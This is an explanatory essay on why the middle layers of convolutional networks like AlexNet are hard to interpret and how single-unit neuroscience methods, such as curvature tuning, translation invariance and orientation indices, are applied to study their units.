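# The Black Box Problem in Deep Convolutional Networks and the Single-Unit Methods of Neuroscience

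## Why the middle and higher layers are hard to read, and what neuroscience offers

A convolutional network is a program that processes images, most often to sort them into categories. It passes each image through a stack of layers, and each layer slides a set of small numerical templates (filters) over the output of the layer before. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the filters by adjusting millions of numbers until the network's answers on example images are mostly right. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, along with the value of every computing element for any image. The black box problem is that such a printout explains very little. For most of the elements between the first layer and the last, nobody can say in plain terms what they represent or how they compute it.

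Neuroscientists have faced a version of this problem for decades, with much worse access to the system they study. Their classic method is to pick one cell in an animal's visual cortex, show the animal many images, and record which ones make the cell fire. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) applied the same method to AlexNet, the network used in many of the founding experiments, and called this approach "artiphysiology".

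### How AlexNet works

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), described AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A variant won that year's ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the percentage of test images whose true label is not among the network's five most likely guesses.

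Each computing element, or unit, does something simple. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, describe the usual kind: it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. For a unit in AlexNet's first layer the inputs are the red, green and blue values of a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, 363 numbers in all, so its activation is

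a = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆₃x₃₆₃)

where the x's are pixel values, the w's are the weights that make up the filter, and b is a constant (the bias). Taking the maximum with zero is rectification. A toy filter over three pixels in a row, with weights −1, 0 and +1 and no bias, shows the effect. Brightnesses of 10, 10 and 200 give 190. An even grey of 100, 100 and 100 gives 0. The reversed edge, 200, 10 and 10, gives −190, which rectification turns into 0. The unit therefore responds to an edge that runs from dark to light and stays silent for one that runs from light to dark.

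AlexNet's first layer applies each of its 96 filters at every fourth pixel across and down the image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a 55 by 55 grid of units with identical weights. Pooling then takes the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, at every second position, which shrinks the grid to 27 by 27 and discards some information about exact position. Next, a normalisation step divides each value by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels. The second layer takes the result as its input image, with 96 values at each position instead of the photograph's three.

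Repeating these steps widens the receptive field, the part of the photograph that can affect a unit. The five convolutional layers are followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer and the units are no longer arranged on a grid. The last layer has one unit for each category, and a final step converts the units' values into probabilities.

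| Layer | Distinct filters or units | Inputs to each | Weights in the layer | Receptive field, in pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 34,848 | 11 |
| Conv2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 | 307,200 | 51 |
| Conv3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 884,736 | 99 |
| Conv4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 663,552 | 131 |
| Conv5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 442,368 | 163 |
| FC6 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37,748,736 | whole image |
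| FC7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | whole image |
| FC8 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4,096,000 | whole image |

The network has about 60.9 million weights, more than 96% of them in the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers still matter, because Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of them made the network worse. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input from only half of the channels in the layer below, because the network had to fit on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, treats that split and the normalisation step as historical artifacts and omits them from its own version.

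Published counts of AlexNet's units differ, so a claim that some percentage of units has a property depends heavily on which count is the denominator. Krizhevsky and colleagues give 650,000. Pospisil and colleagues give over 1.5 million because they count a unit's value before rectification, after rectification, after pooling and after normalisation as separate units. Most of the 1.5 million are copies of one another at different image positions. Keeping only the central copy in each convolutional channel, and every unit in the fully connected layers, leaves 22,096 unique units. Ignoring the separate processing stages as well reduces the count to 10,568, one for each distinct set of weights.

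Training starts from small random weights. The procedure feeds in labelled photographs, 128 at a time from a collection of 1.2 million, and measures how far the output probabilities are from the right answer, which is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other 999. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Kriegeskorte and Golan explain that for a single connection, this effect is the activation of the unit the connection comes from multiplied by the sensitivity of the error to the summed input of the unit it goes to. Krizhevsky and his co-authors ran this procedure for five to six days.

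AlexNet is long obsolete as a classifier, and convolutional networks are now used alongside vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them using weights computed from the image itself. In 2026 transformers are the usual choice for large general-purpose vision models, while convolutional networks remain common where data, memory or power are limited. Single-unit methods need only units that an experimenter can record and silence, so in principle they also work on transformers, but a finding about AlexNet's filters is weak evidence about a transformer.

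### Where legibility ends

The first layer is readable because the 363 weights in each filter multiply red, green and blue values, and can therefore be printed as a small colour tile. Pospisil and colleagues printed all 96 filters, and many are striped patches with a particular orientation and spacing, rather like the receptive fields of cells in V1, the first stage of visual cortex. The tile is also the filter's best stimulus, because for inputs of a fixed overall strength, the weighted sum is largest when the input pattern matches the weight pattern. In this layer, the picture of the filter therefore shows both what the unit responds to and how it does so.

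Displaying weights as images no longer works two layers up. A Conv3 filter has 3 by 3 by 256 weights, which multiply the outputs of 256 earlier channels. If the filter were printed as 256 small grey grids, a bright square in the 140th would mean "add more when channel 140 of the second layer is active at the upper left", which is useless until someone finds out what channel 140 responds to. That channel's own 1,200 weights in turn multiply the outputs of first-layer channels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) noted that researchers mostly limited their pictures of features to the first layer, the only one where features can be projected directly into pixels. *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the online journal Distill, likewise notes that pictures of first-layer weights are common but hardly anyone looks at the rest.

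The output layer is somewhat easier to read than the middle layers because each of its units has a category name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, also in Distill, suggests that so much research concentrated on the input and output layers because their meaning is clear. But a name such as "red wolf" only identifies what the unit was trained to signal. We still don't know whether fur, ears or a snowy background drives its response.

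Rectification makes the middle layers hard to read. If units passed on plain weighted sums, a unit at any depth would still be a weighted sum of pixels, and one could multiply the layers together and print it as a single picture. For example, a second filter can reverse the signs of the toy edge filter (+1, 0, −1), and a unit in the next layer can add the two rectified outputs. That unit detects edges in both directions, giving 190 for a dark-to-light edge and 190 for a light-to-dark edge. But multiplying the weights through as if rectification were absent gives −1 + 1, 0 + 0 and +1 − 1, which is a blank picture. Pooling adds to the difficulty, because which of nine positions supplies the value changes from one image to the next. One can still approximate the network by a linear one for any single photograph, but a different photograph switches other units on and off and needs a different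 approximation.

The features themselves may also be hard to name. A programmer who built a face detector by hand could name its parts, e.g. an eye finder. AlexNet's labels constrain only the final answer, so training can produce any intermediate features that lower the error, whether or not English has words for them. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point to computed preferred images for a similar network, VGG-M. Early units prefer edges and final units prefer recognisable objects, but some of the textures that units in between prefer defy meaningful description.

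The network also spreads information over many units. An FC7 unit receives 4,096 values, and small changes in hundreds of them may affect it more than a large change in any one. AlexNet's training probably encourages this spreading. Krizhevsky and his co-authors used dropout, which sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability 0.5 each time a training image goes through, so that a unit cannot depend on particular other units. Some units also respond strongly to several unrelated features, so not every unit can be described by a single label.

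### Three questions in one phrase

People who call a network a black box may mean that they do not know what a unit responds to, how the earlier layers produce that response, or what the network uses the response for. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others, and a good deal of confusion in this literature comes from assuming that it does.

An experiment by Zeiler and Fergus shows that strong activity in a channel does not guarantee that the channel is important to the classification. They slid a grey square over test photographs and recorded, for each position of the square, the probability that the network gave to the correct category and the activity of the Conv5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. For a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face reduced both. For a picture of a car, the most active channel responded to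 the lettering, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A researcher who had correctly identified that channel as a text detector would have been wrong to conclude that the network recognised this car by its text. Three hand-picked photographs are too few to establish how often this happens.

Explaining how a network computes its output requires yet another kind of answer, and *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes an unusually complete one. Gonçalves and Welchman trained a convolutional network to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye, which requires working out which points in the two images correspond. They traced the size and sign of the connection weights and found that the network relied mainly on negative weights that suppressed false matches, where one might have expected positive weights that detected true ones.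 They could then write the strategy as a short mathematical model, which they could not have derived from a list of the units' preferred images.

Accuracy scores don't show how the middle and higher layers work. A top-5 error of 15.3% describes the last layer's output on a set of test images, and networks with very different internals can produce it. One can even build an example without training anything. If two channels in a layer are swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes exactly the same function with its units in different places. (In AlexNet's first two layers, one would also have to adjust the normalisation step, which depends on the order of the channels.) Kriegeskorte and Golan note that any set of weights typically has many such equivalents. Similarly, Storrs and Kriegeskorte note that a model's success at a task humans do well is not strong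 evidence that it performs similar internal computations. They cite a case where networks predicted which kinds of object monkeys and humans would confuse, but not which particular images.

A network can also score well despite faults that are obvious once someone looks inside it. AlexNet's design had already won its competition when Zeiler and Fergus visualised its first two layers. They found first-layer filters for very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and second-layer features that contained artifacts of the four-pixel spacing. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the spacing to two, and classification improved.

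### Recording from single neurons

In single-unit recording, an experimenter lowers a very fine electrode into the brain until its tip lies close to one neuron. Each time the neuron fires, the electrode picks up a brief change in voltage, called a spike. The experimenter presents a stimulus several times, counts the spikes, averages the counts and moves on to the next stimulus. Plotting the average count against some property of the stimulus shows the neuron's tuning.

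David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made the method famous with their recordings from the visual cortex of cats, which they began publishing in 1959. Most of the cortical cells responded little to spots of light, which work well for cells in the retina, but strongly to a bar or an edge in the right place and at the right angle. Turning the bar or edge away from that angle reduced or abolished the response. To explain this, they proposed that "simple" cells, which are sensitive to exact position, each sum a row of inputs with spot-like receptive fields, and that "complex" cells, which tolerate small shifts, each combine the outputs of several simple cells with the same preferred angle. This scheme resembles the filtering and then pooling in convolutional networks because the designers of those networks drew on this picture of visual cortex.

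In 1972 Horace Barlow turned the practice of recording single neurons into a theory, which he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He held that perception should be explained by the activity of single neurons, that sensory systems represent the world with as few active neurons as possible, and that a high-level neuron stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word. If that were right, recording neurons one at a time would eventually produce something like a dictionary of what each one represents. Much of the appeal of single-unit work on artificial networks rests on the same hope.

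Recordings further along the visual pathway gave the doctrine some support. In V4, a middle stage, Pasupathy and Connor showed monkeys 362 images, made from 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations each, and found many neurons that responded to a particular curvature at a particular place on a shape's outline. Pospisil and colleagues later used the same images and found similar tuning in AlexNet. In IT, the late stage for recognising objects, Charles Gross and colleagues reported a cell that responded best to the silhouette of a monkey's hand. Outside the visual pathway, in the medial temporal lobe of epilepsy patients, Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded cells in 2005 that fired in response to very different pictures of one famous person. Barrett and colleagues summarise the standard account that grew out of such work, in which receptive fields become larger along the pathway, preferred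 features become more complex, and responses become more invariant to changes in appearance.

A weakness of the single-unit method is that physiologists concentrated on neurons with clear tuning partly because their equipment could record little else. Later studies found that such neurons are relatively uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry a great deal of information about the task, especially when analysed together. Researchers who apply the method to networks face the same dispute about how much to focus on clearly tuned units.

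### What changes when the subject is a network

The most immediate difference is that network units have no noise. A neuron gives a different spike count each time the same image appears, while an AlexNet unit gives the same number every time, provided dropout is off. A researcher who leaves the network in training mode will record random variation and may mistake it for a property of the units. Noise in the neurons' responses can also make a model appear to fit them worse than it does. Pospisil and colleagues fitted the same model of shape tuning to V4 neurons and AlexNet units, and it appeared to fit the typical unit in most layers somewhat better than the typical neuron. After they corrected for the neurons' variability, the model fit the typical neuron better than the typical unit in any layer.

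Repeated trials, and the usual statistics that depend on them, are pointless for the same reason. In a network, the uncertainty comes from the choice of images and the training run. Barrett et al. describe work in which networks trained from different random starting weights learned overlapping representations, although their individual units differed. Training a second network therefore serves the same purpose as recording from a second monkey, and a striking unit found in one network is only anecdotal evidence until someone finds a similar unit in another.

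Experimenters also have more access to a network than to a brain. An electrode samples only a few cells, and the sample is biased towards those that fire often enough for the experimenter to notice. In a network, experimenters can record every unit, including the silent ones, which may be numerous. Across AlexNet's layers, 13% of units did not respond to any of the 362 shapes. Recording sessions are limited because animals tire and the tissue around an electrode suffers, whereas a network, as Storrs and Kriegeskorte note, can process thousands or millions of stimuli. Experimenters can also delete any combination of units in a network and restore them afterwards, which is not possible with surgery on a brain.

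Researchers studying these networks also know all the weights, every image used in training, and the rule that turned those images into weights. Each step of the computation is differentiable, except that rectification has a corner at zero, which causes no trouble in practice. Researchers can therefore calculate how to change an image to raise a chosen unit's activation, which physiologists can only approach by trial and error.

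Some differences between AlexNet's units and neurons make physiologists' methods harder to apply. Each unit gives one value per image, with no time course, no adaptation and no feedback from later layers. A unit can have positive weights on some outgoing connections and negative weights on others, whereas neurons are usually classed as either excitatory or inhibitory. Before rectification, a unit's value can also be negative, unlike a firing rate. An index designed for spike counts may therefore give meaningless results on raw network activations, so a study has to state at which stage of the layer it recorded.

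Barrett and colleagues observed in 2018 that researchers still did not fully understand the solutions that networks learn, even though they had complete access to the networks and the components were much simpler than the brain's. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had given a related warning the year before, when they applied standard neuroscience analyses to a simulated microprocessor with fully known wiring and recovered little of how it works. Better access removes many of the practical obstacles that physiologists face, but the experimenter still has to choose which units to record and which images to show them.

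## Choosing units and measuring their tuning with designed stimuli

Physiologists had a test for tuning to outline curvature in V4 neurons well before anyone applied it to a network. Many of the neurons with this tuning keep the same preferences when the shape moves within the receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues asked whether AlexNet contains units with both properties. Their paper is a good guide to tuning studies in general because they report almost every choice they made, including some that mattered a good deal.

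### Choosing a network and training copies of it

A researcher who wants to explain a particular model has to record from that model. If the question is what training on photographs tends to produce, any standard network will do, and a small, widely used one lets other people check the result on the same units. Pospisil and colleagues used a trained AlexNet from Caffe, a deep-learning software library, and numbered its units from zero in Caffe's order, so anyone can load the same file and find Conv2-113, the 114th filter of the second convolutional layer. The recording doesn't require much programming either. *DNNBrain* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a toolbox that extracts the activations of chosen layers, channels and units with simple commands.

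The drawback is that Conv2-113 exists only in that file, and a retrained AlexNet may have no unit that corresponds to it. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-type networks that differed only in their starting weights. Each classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of validation images correctly. The researchers then matched each channel in one network with the channel in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated best with it. In the first layer, these best correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some channels had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no close one. The average match was highest in Conv1 and lowest in Conv4.

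Some matches also became much worse when Li and colleagues required a separate partner for each channel. They suggest that the networks may devote different numbers of channels to the same features. If one network has six channels for faces and the other has five, the sixth must pair with something almost unrelated. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) uses a measure that compares sets of units and counts a match only within a fixed tolerance. It reports very low similarity for most convolutional layers, and almost none in deep networks. Unlike correlation, this measure gives no credit for partial resemblance, which probably explains some of the gap between the two results.

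Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, compared whole layers instead. They trained ten copies of each network, measured how differently a layer responded to every pair of 1,000 test images, and calculated how much of the variance in those differences two copies shared. The shared variance fell to 62% in layer FC6 of AlexNet and was 44% in the last layer of a smaller network, All-CNN-C. Category averages still matched fairly well across the copies of All-CNN-C, with 88% shared variance, and most of the mismatch concerned individual images within a category. This measure does not compare individual units, so it cannot identify the ones that differ. But it does show that some units lack an exact counterpart in other copies, since the layers would otherwise match completely.

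For a claim about what training produces, 384 channels from one network count as a single sample. Mehrer and colleagues suggest drawing conclusions from groups of networks, which in a tuning study means repeating the analysis in each network and reporting the spread. Pospisil and colleagues recorded from only one trained network. Their existence claims are safe because anyone can load that network and check them, but their data don't show how much their percentages would change after retraining.

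### Choosing the layer, the stage and the unit

Pospisil and colleagues recorded from every layer, as a hypothesis about depth requires. Within each layer, they recorded every stage of processing, from the weighted sum through rectification to pooling and normalisation. Their main comparisons use the weighted sum. The later stages tended to give somewhat poorer curvature fits and less invariance.

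Recording after rectification captures the values that the next layer receives, but it loses information about suppression. A unit whose weighted sum is −5 for one shape and −50 for another gives 0 for both after rectification, and many rectified units gave 0 for nearly every shape. Recording before rectification keeps the difference but breaks any index that assumes positive firing rates. A common index divides the difference between the best and worst response by their sum, and lies between 0 and 1 for a neuron. For a unit whose best response is 10 and whose worst is −8, the index is 18/2 = 9. Correlations can be computed with negative values, which is one reason to prefer them. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of models trained to predict activity in mouse V1, had the same problem with 108 output units that could go negative, and adapted each of its tuning measures to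 signed values.

In a convolutional layer, measuring one unit per channel is enough, since the others are shifted copies of it. The unit at the centre of the grid is the best choice because its receptive field lies inside the image. The receptive field of a unit near the border extends past the edge, and the network fills the missing part with zeros.

Sampling at random from all of AlexNet's units would heavily over-represent Conv1, because 44% of the network's about 659,000 units are copies of that layer's 96 filters. Taking one unit per channel fixes this but creates a milder imbalance towards the fully connected layers, which have no copies to remove. Those layers supply 18,384 of the 22,096 units (83%) that Pospisil and colleagues analysed. Any percentage for "all units" in their study therefore mostly describes FC6, FC7 and FC8, and comparing layers is more informative.

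### Fitting the images to the receptive field

The stimuli were Pasupathy and Connor's 362 images, which show 51 shapes at up to eight rotations each (a circle, for example, needs only one). Pospisil and colleagues drew the shapes in white on a black background of 227 by 227 pixels, the size of AlexNet's input, and made the largest shape, a circle, 32 pixels across. They left Conv1 out of the main analysis because its 11-pixel field is too small for a shape of that size. Conv2's field is 51 pixels wide, so the shapes fit inside it with a little room to be shifted.

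A width calculated from the wiring is only an upper limit, because the weights near the edge of the field may be too small to affect the response. So the experimenters also measured each field, much as a physiologist would. They moved the whole set of shapes sideways in two-pixel steps over a span of 100 pixels, and found the longest unbroken stretch of positions where at least one shape produced a different response from plain black. They subtracted the width of the widest shape and added one, because a wide shape touches the field before its centre reaches it. A stretch of 82 pixels, for example, gives a field of 82 − 32 + 1 = 51 pixels. They kept only units whose field had room for three two-pixel shifts of the whole set.

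In the monkey experiments, Pasupathy and Connor scaled the shapes to each neuron's receptive field. Keeping one size for the whole network means that every layer is tested with the same images, but the largest shape then spans 63% of the maximum receptive field in Conv2 and only 20% in Conv5. Pospisil and colleagues also tried larger shapes and dimmer shapes, and report that neither change made much difference.

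Experimenters also need to check that the stimuli drive the units. In the convolutional layers, the range of responses to the shapes was about as wide as the range for photographs, or wider. From FC6 onwards, it was only between a third and a half as wide. Across all the shapes, 13% of units gave zero every time, and another 7% responded to exactly one image. Such units may still respond strongly to a photograph of a bookcase, so having no measurable tuning on this set does not mean they are dead.

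A unit that responds to only a few shapes can produce a meaningless fit, so the experimenters set limits on sparseness. They used kurtosis,

K = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / σ⁴

where xᵢ is the response to shape i, x̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's responses, and n is 362. They kept units between 2.9 and 42, the range they found in V4. A bell-shaped spread of responses scores 3. A unit that responds to one shape and ignores the others scores 360. One that responds equally to nine shapes and to nothing else scores about 38 and passes, while with eight shapes it scores about 43 and fails. The rule is sensible for finding V4-like units, but it also guarantees that the survivors resemble V4 neurons in this respect, so nobody should count the resemblance as a finding.

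### Fitting the curvature model

The model came from Pasupathy and Connor's work on V4, and its full name is the angular position and curvature model. It does not take pixels as input. Someone first describes each outline as a list of boundary elements, each with a curvature c, from −1 for a sharp concavity to +1 for a sharp convexity, and an angular position a around the centre of the shape. The predicted response to shape i is

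Rᵢ = k · maxⱼ [ exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μa)² / 2σa²) ]

where j runs over the elements of the outline. The parameter μc is the curvature the unit prefers and σc is the width of its tuning for curvature, so a small σc means that the response drops quickly as the curvature departs from μc. Likewise μa is the preferred angular position and σa the width of tuning for it. The constant k scales the prediction to the size of the unit's responses. Because the formula takes the maximum over elements, only the best-matching part of the outline counts, and a shape with two good corners gets no more than a shape with one.

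For Conv2-113, the best fit in the text of the paper has μc = 1.0, σc = 0.39, μa = 135° and σa = 23°. These values describe a unit tuned to a sharp point at the upper left. The model predicts the full response, k, to a sharp point exactly there, 0.15k to the same point at the far left (180°), and 0.20k to a gentle bulge (curvature 0.3) at the upper left. For a shape with both the misplaced point and the gentle bulge, it predicts the larger value, 0.20k. The predictions correlated with the unit's 362 measured responses at r = 0.78, so the model accounts for about 61% of the variance, which is good for five parameters. The eight shapes that drove the unit most all had a point at the upper left.

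Pospisil and colleagues give σc as 0.39 in the text and 0.53 in a figure legend, and both values remain in the published version. Their table of fitted parameters has 0.39, though it also has r = 0.76 and μc = 0.9. To fit the model, they tried 16 values of each parameter, 65,536 combinations in all, and kept the combination with the highest correlation. The 16 widths for curvature run from 0.01 to 0.98 in equal ratios, and 0.39 and 0.53 are neighbours on that scale, as are 0.9 and 1.0 among the preferred curvatures. So the numbers probably come from slightly different runs, and 0.39 has more support. Using 0.53 instead would change the prediction for the gentle bulge from 0.20k to 0.42k.

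The grid's end-points match the extremes that the model had reached in V4 neurons, and the narrowest σa it contains is 23°. Conv2-113 may be more sharply tuned for angle than that, but the procedure could not have detected it. A parameter at the end of its permitted range should always prompt a second fit with a wider range.

### Testing invariance

The V4 property requires both a good fit at the centre of the field and responses that keep the shapes in roughly the same order when they are moved. Pospisil and colleagues tested the second requirement by presenting the shapes at different positions. In one V4 neuron, the responses to 56 shapes at the centre had a correlation of 0.97 with the responses to the same shapes a sixth of the field's width away. The neuron fired less at the second position, but the same shapes still produced the strongest responses.

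Conv2-113's shape tuning changed with position. With the shapes 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the correlation with its responses at the centre was close to zero. It was still responding strongly, but to different shapes, so a researcher who had measured only response strength would have wrongly concluded that the unit tolerates a 13-pixel shift.

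To put a single number on this, the experimenters defined a translation-invariance index,

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i, and both sums run over all pairs of different positions. It is 1 when the pattern of preferences is the same everywhere and only the strength changes, and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. With only two positions it is the ordinary correlation. With more, it gives greater weight to positions where the responses vary more. Suppose a unit gives 2, 4 and 6 to three shapes at the centre, 1, 2 and 3 a little to one side, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 near the edge, where the order has reversed. The three pairwise correlations are 1, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.33. TI is 0.74, because the reversal involves very weak responses. That is usually what one wants, but it does mean that a high TI can coexist with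 changed preferences at the margin of the field. Conv2-113 scored 0.70, which sounds respectable until one sees how quickly its correlations collapse, so it is worth plotting correlation against distance as well as reporting the index.

Averaged over Conv2, the correlation fell off much faster than the response. In deeper layers the two curves came closer together, and in FC7 the correlation hardly fell even for shifts larger than the shapes. The median TI came near or exceeded the median of 39 V4 neurons from a second monkey study, by El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy, only from Conv5 onwards. Curvature fits improved only modestly over the same layers, so the early layers differ from V4 mainly in invariance. Vertical and horizontal shifts gave similar scores (r = 0.79).

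The step size also matters. In Conv4 the correlation had small peaks eight pixels apart, which matches the spacing at which Conv2 samples the image. A shift of eight pixels moves the input to Conv2 by one whole grid position and leaves the pattern almost intact, but a shift of four does not. An experimenter who tested only multiples of eight would therefore overestimate the invariance.

In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) looked for another kind of invariance, to size. ResNet18 is a newer convolutional network whose blocks add their input to their output. Longon hypothesised that a channel carries a small version of a feature at the block's input and a larger version in the block's output before the addition, so that the sum responds to both. For the centre unit of each channel, Longon synthesised one image that strongly drives the input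 and another that strongly drives the output before the addition. A channel passed if doubling the size of the first image raised its response before the addition, and if its responses to the two images after the addition differed by a factor of less than 1.5. In two of the intermediate blocks, 23 and 46 channels passed, about 18% of each block. Longon acknowledges that the evidence comes only from synthesised images. Two images per channel are also a much weaker test than 362 shapes, because a unit can respond equally to two images without keeping its order of preference among many.

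### Shuffles, untrained weights and neural noise

The model is flexible and each fit is the best of 65,536 candidates, so good fits could arise by chance. To test this, Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the 362 shapes and fitted the model again. They report that r was below 0.07 for 99% of units with the shuffled responses and above 0.07 for 99% of units with the real ones.

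The shuffled figure seems too low for the procedure described. Correlations between any fixed prediction and randomly shuffled responses to 362 shapes scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√361, or about 0.053. Roughly 9% of them should exceed 0.07 without any fitting, and choosing the best of many models can only raise that share. A replication should therefore give higher shuffled values. The conclusion still holds, because 0.78 is almost fifteen standard deviations from zero.

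A shuffle is an easy control to pass, however. It destroys every systematic relation between shape and response, so a unit that only responds to the amount of white on the left will also pass it. The untrained network was a harder test. With random weights, about 14% of units had a curvature fit above 0.5, though none reached the top of the trained range. The median for V4 neurons, before any allowance for noise, was 0.48, so an r of 0.5 is typical of a recorded neuron but is no evidence that training produced curvature tuning. Random weights reduced invariance more than curvature fit, and hardly any untrained unit in the fully connected layers exceeded the trained median. Since the two networks have the same wiring, pooling and filters that repeat across the image are not enough to make single units invariant.

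Comparing units with neurons required a correction on the neurons' side. Pasupathy and Connor had shown each shape only three to five times, so the average for each shape still contained some random variation, which no model of tuning could predict. Pospisil and colleagues removed its effect with

R² = (β² − s²/n) / (α² + β² − (m − 1)s²/n)

Here β² is the variation that the model explains, α² is the variation it misses, s² is the variance between repeats of the same shape, n is the number of repeats and m is the number of shapes. They first took square roots of the responses, which makes the variance between repeats roughly equal for weak and strong responses. For a neuron with β² = 100 and α² = 300, the uncorrected R² is 100/400 = 0.25, so r = 0.5. With 362 shapes, four repeats and s² = 2, noise accounts for 180.5 of the total variation of 400. The corrected R² is 99.5/219.5 = 0.45, and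 r rises to 0.67. A correction of this size can reverse a comparison, and here it reversed the one between the typical neuron and the typical unit.

The formula does not apply to TI, which is not a correlation coefficient, so the experimenters estimated the effect of noise by simulation. For each V4 neuron, they simulated a perfectly invariant neuron with the same average responses, added realistic firing noise, and recorded how far TI fell below 1 over 100 simulated experiments. The drop was small for the most invariant neurons and did not change the comparison between layers.

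### Orientation tuning in newer networks

Recent tuning studies tend to measure orientation using gratings, which are striped patterns. The most thorough one studied vision transformers, so its results do not carry over to convolutional networks, but its methods do. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, used 720 gratings, combining 36 orientations, four phases (stripe positions) and five stripe spacings.

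Mohan and colleagues first had to decide what counts as a unit. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each image patch, and every layer adds to their values. Rotating this list and adjusting the weights to compensate would not change what the network computes, so there is no particular reason for any single number to be meaningful. They measured these numbers anyway as a baseline. To follow units through training, they used the numbers that come just after a nonlinear function, which cannot be freely rotated in this way. Their main results concern the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. In all three cases they averaged over the patches instead of recording one central unit, so the tuning curves contain no information about position.

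For each unit they computed an orientation index,

OSI = | Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ) | / Σ r(θ)

One can picture each response as an arrow whose length is the response r and whose direction is twice the grating's angle θ (twice, because a grating turned by 180° looks the same). If the arrows are laid end to end, the index is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by their total length. It is 1 if the unit responds at only one orientation and 0 if it responds equally at all of them. Since activations can be negative, Mohan and colleagues first subtract each curve's lowest value. This can make a barely tuned unit look moderately selective. For example, if a unit's response varies smoothly between 99 and 101 as the grating turns, its index is 0.005 on the original values and 0.5 after the subtraction.

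Their shuffle control is more careful than most. They measure each unit at whichever of five stripe spacings gives it the highest index, which inflates the result. If an untuned unit had an independent 5% chance of passing at each spacing, 23% of untuned units would pass at least once. To correct for this, they also compute the index at all five spacings in every shuffle and keep the highest. Their threshold still lets through about 5% of untuned units, so a layer in which 6% of units pass has hardly any orientation tuning. The shuffle also doesn't exclude the unit that varies between 99 and 101, because a smooth curve easily scores higher than a scrambled one, however shallow it is.

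*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* avoids the selection problem in another way, by averaging each unit's responses over phase and stripe spacing before computing the orientation curve. This averaging makes a unit that is sharply tuned at a single spacing look less sharply tuned than it is.

Mohan and colleagues found the most orientation-selective units in early layers, with tuning widths of 15° to 40°, similar to V1. The training method mattered more than network size. In a model trained to fill in missing patches, many units remained selective in deep layers, while in one trained to predict the image patch by patch, the number of selective units dropped early in the network. But Mohan and colleagues compared one published model per method at each size, and retrained copies of the same network can differ considerably, so the ranking of methods needs to be checked on such copies.

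### What a good fit leaves open

A curvature fit describes how a unit responds to white silhouettes. To test whether this description holds for photographs, Pospisil and colleagues took the ten units in each layer that came closest to combining a perfect fit with perfect invariance, and looked for the parts of 50,000 photographs that elicited their strongest responses. The table lists some of these units with their fitted values from the paper.

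| Unit | Fit, r | μc (σc) | μa (σa) | TI | What drives it in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | 0.9 (0.39) | 134° (22°) | 0.70 | Lines at one orientation |
| Conv3-156 | 0.67 | 0.5 (0.01) | 337° (171°) | 0.79 | Lower borders of light objects, often dog paws |
| Conv4-203 | 0.71 | 0.2 (0.16) | 292° (171°) | 0.77 | Vehicle wheels |
| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.9 (0.29) | 89° (30°) | 0.89 | Upward points such as wolf ears and steeples |
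| FC7-3591 | 0.78 | −0.1 (0.16) | 112° (44°) | 0.89 | Starfish, upright rabbit-like ears |
| FC8-271 | 0.73 | −0.1 (0.16) | 112° (114°) | 0.91 | Output unit for "red wolf" |

Conv2-113 turned out to be a line detector. The shapes that excited it most have long edges that run up to a point at the upper left, and the unit was responding to those edges. This also explains why it failed the invariance test, because moving the shape puts a different part of the outline where the unit detects a line. Other Conv2 units with good fits responded as readily to the texture of a bedspread as to the border of an object.

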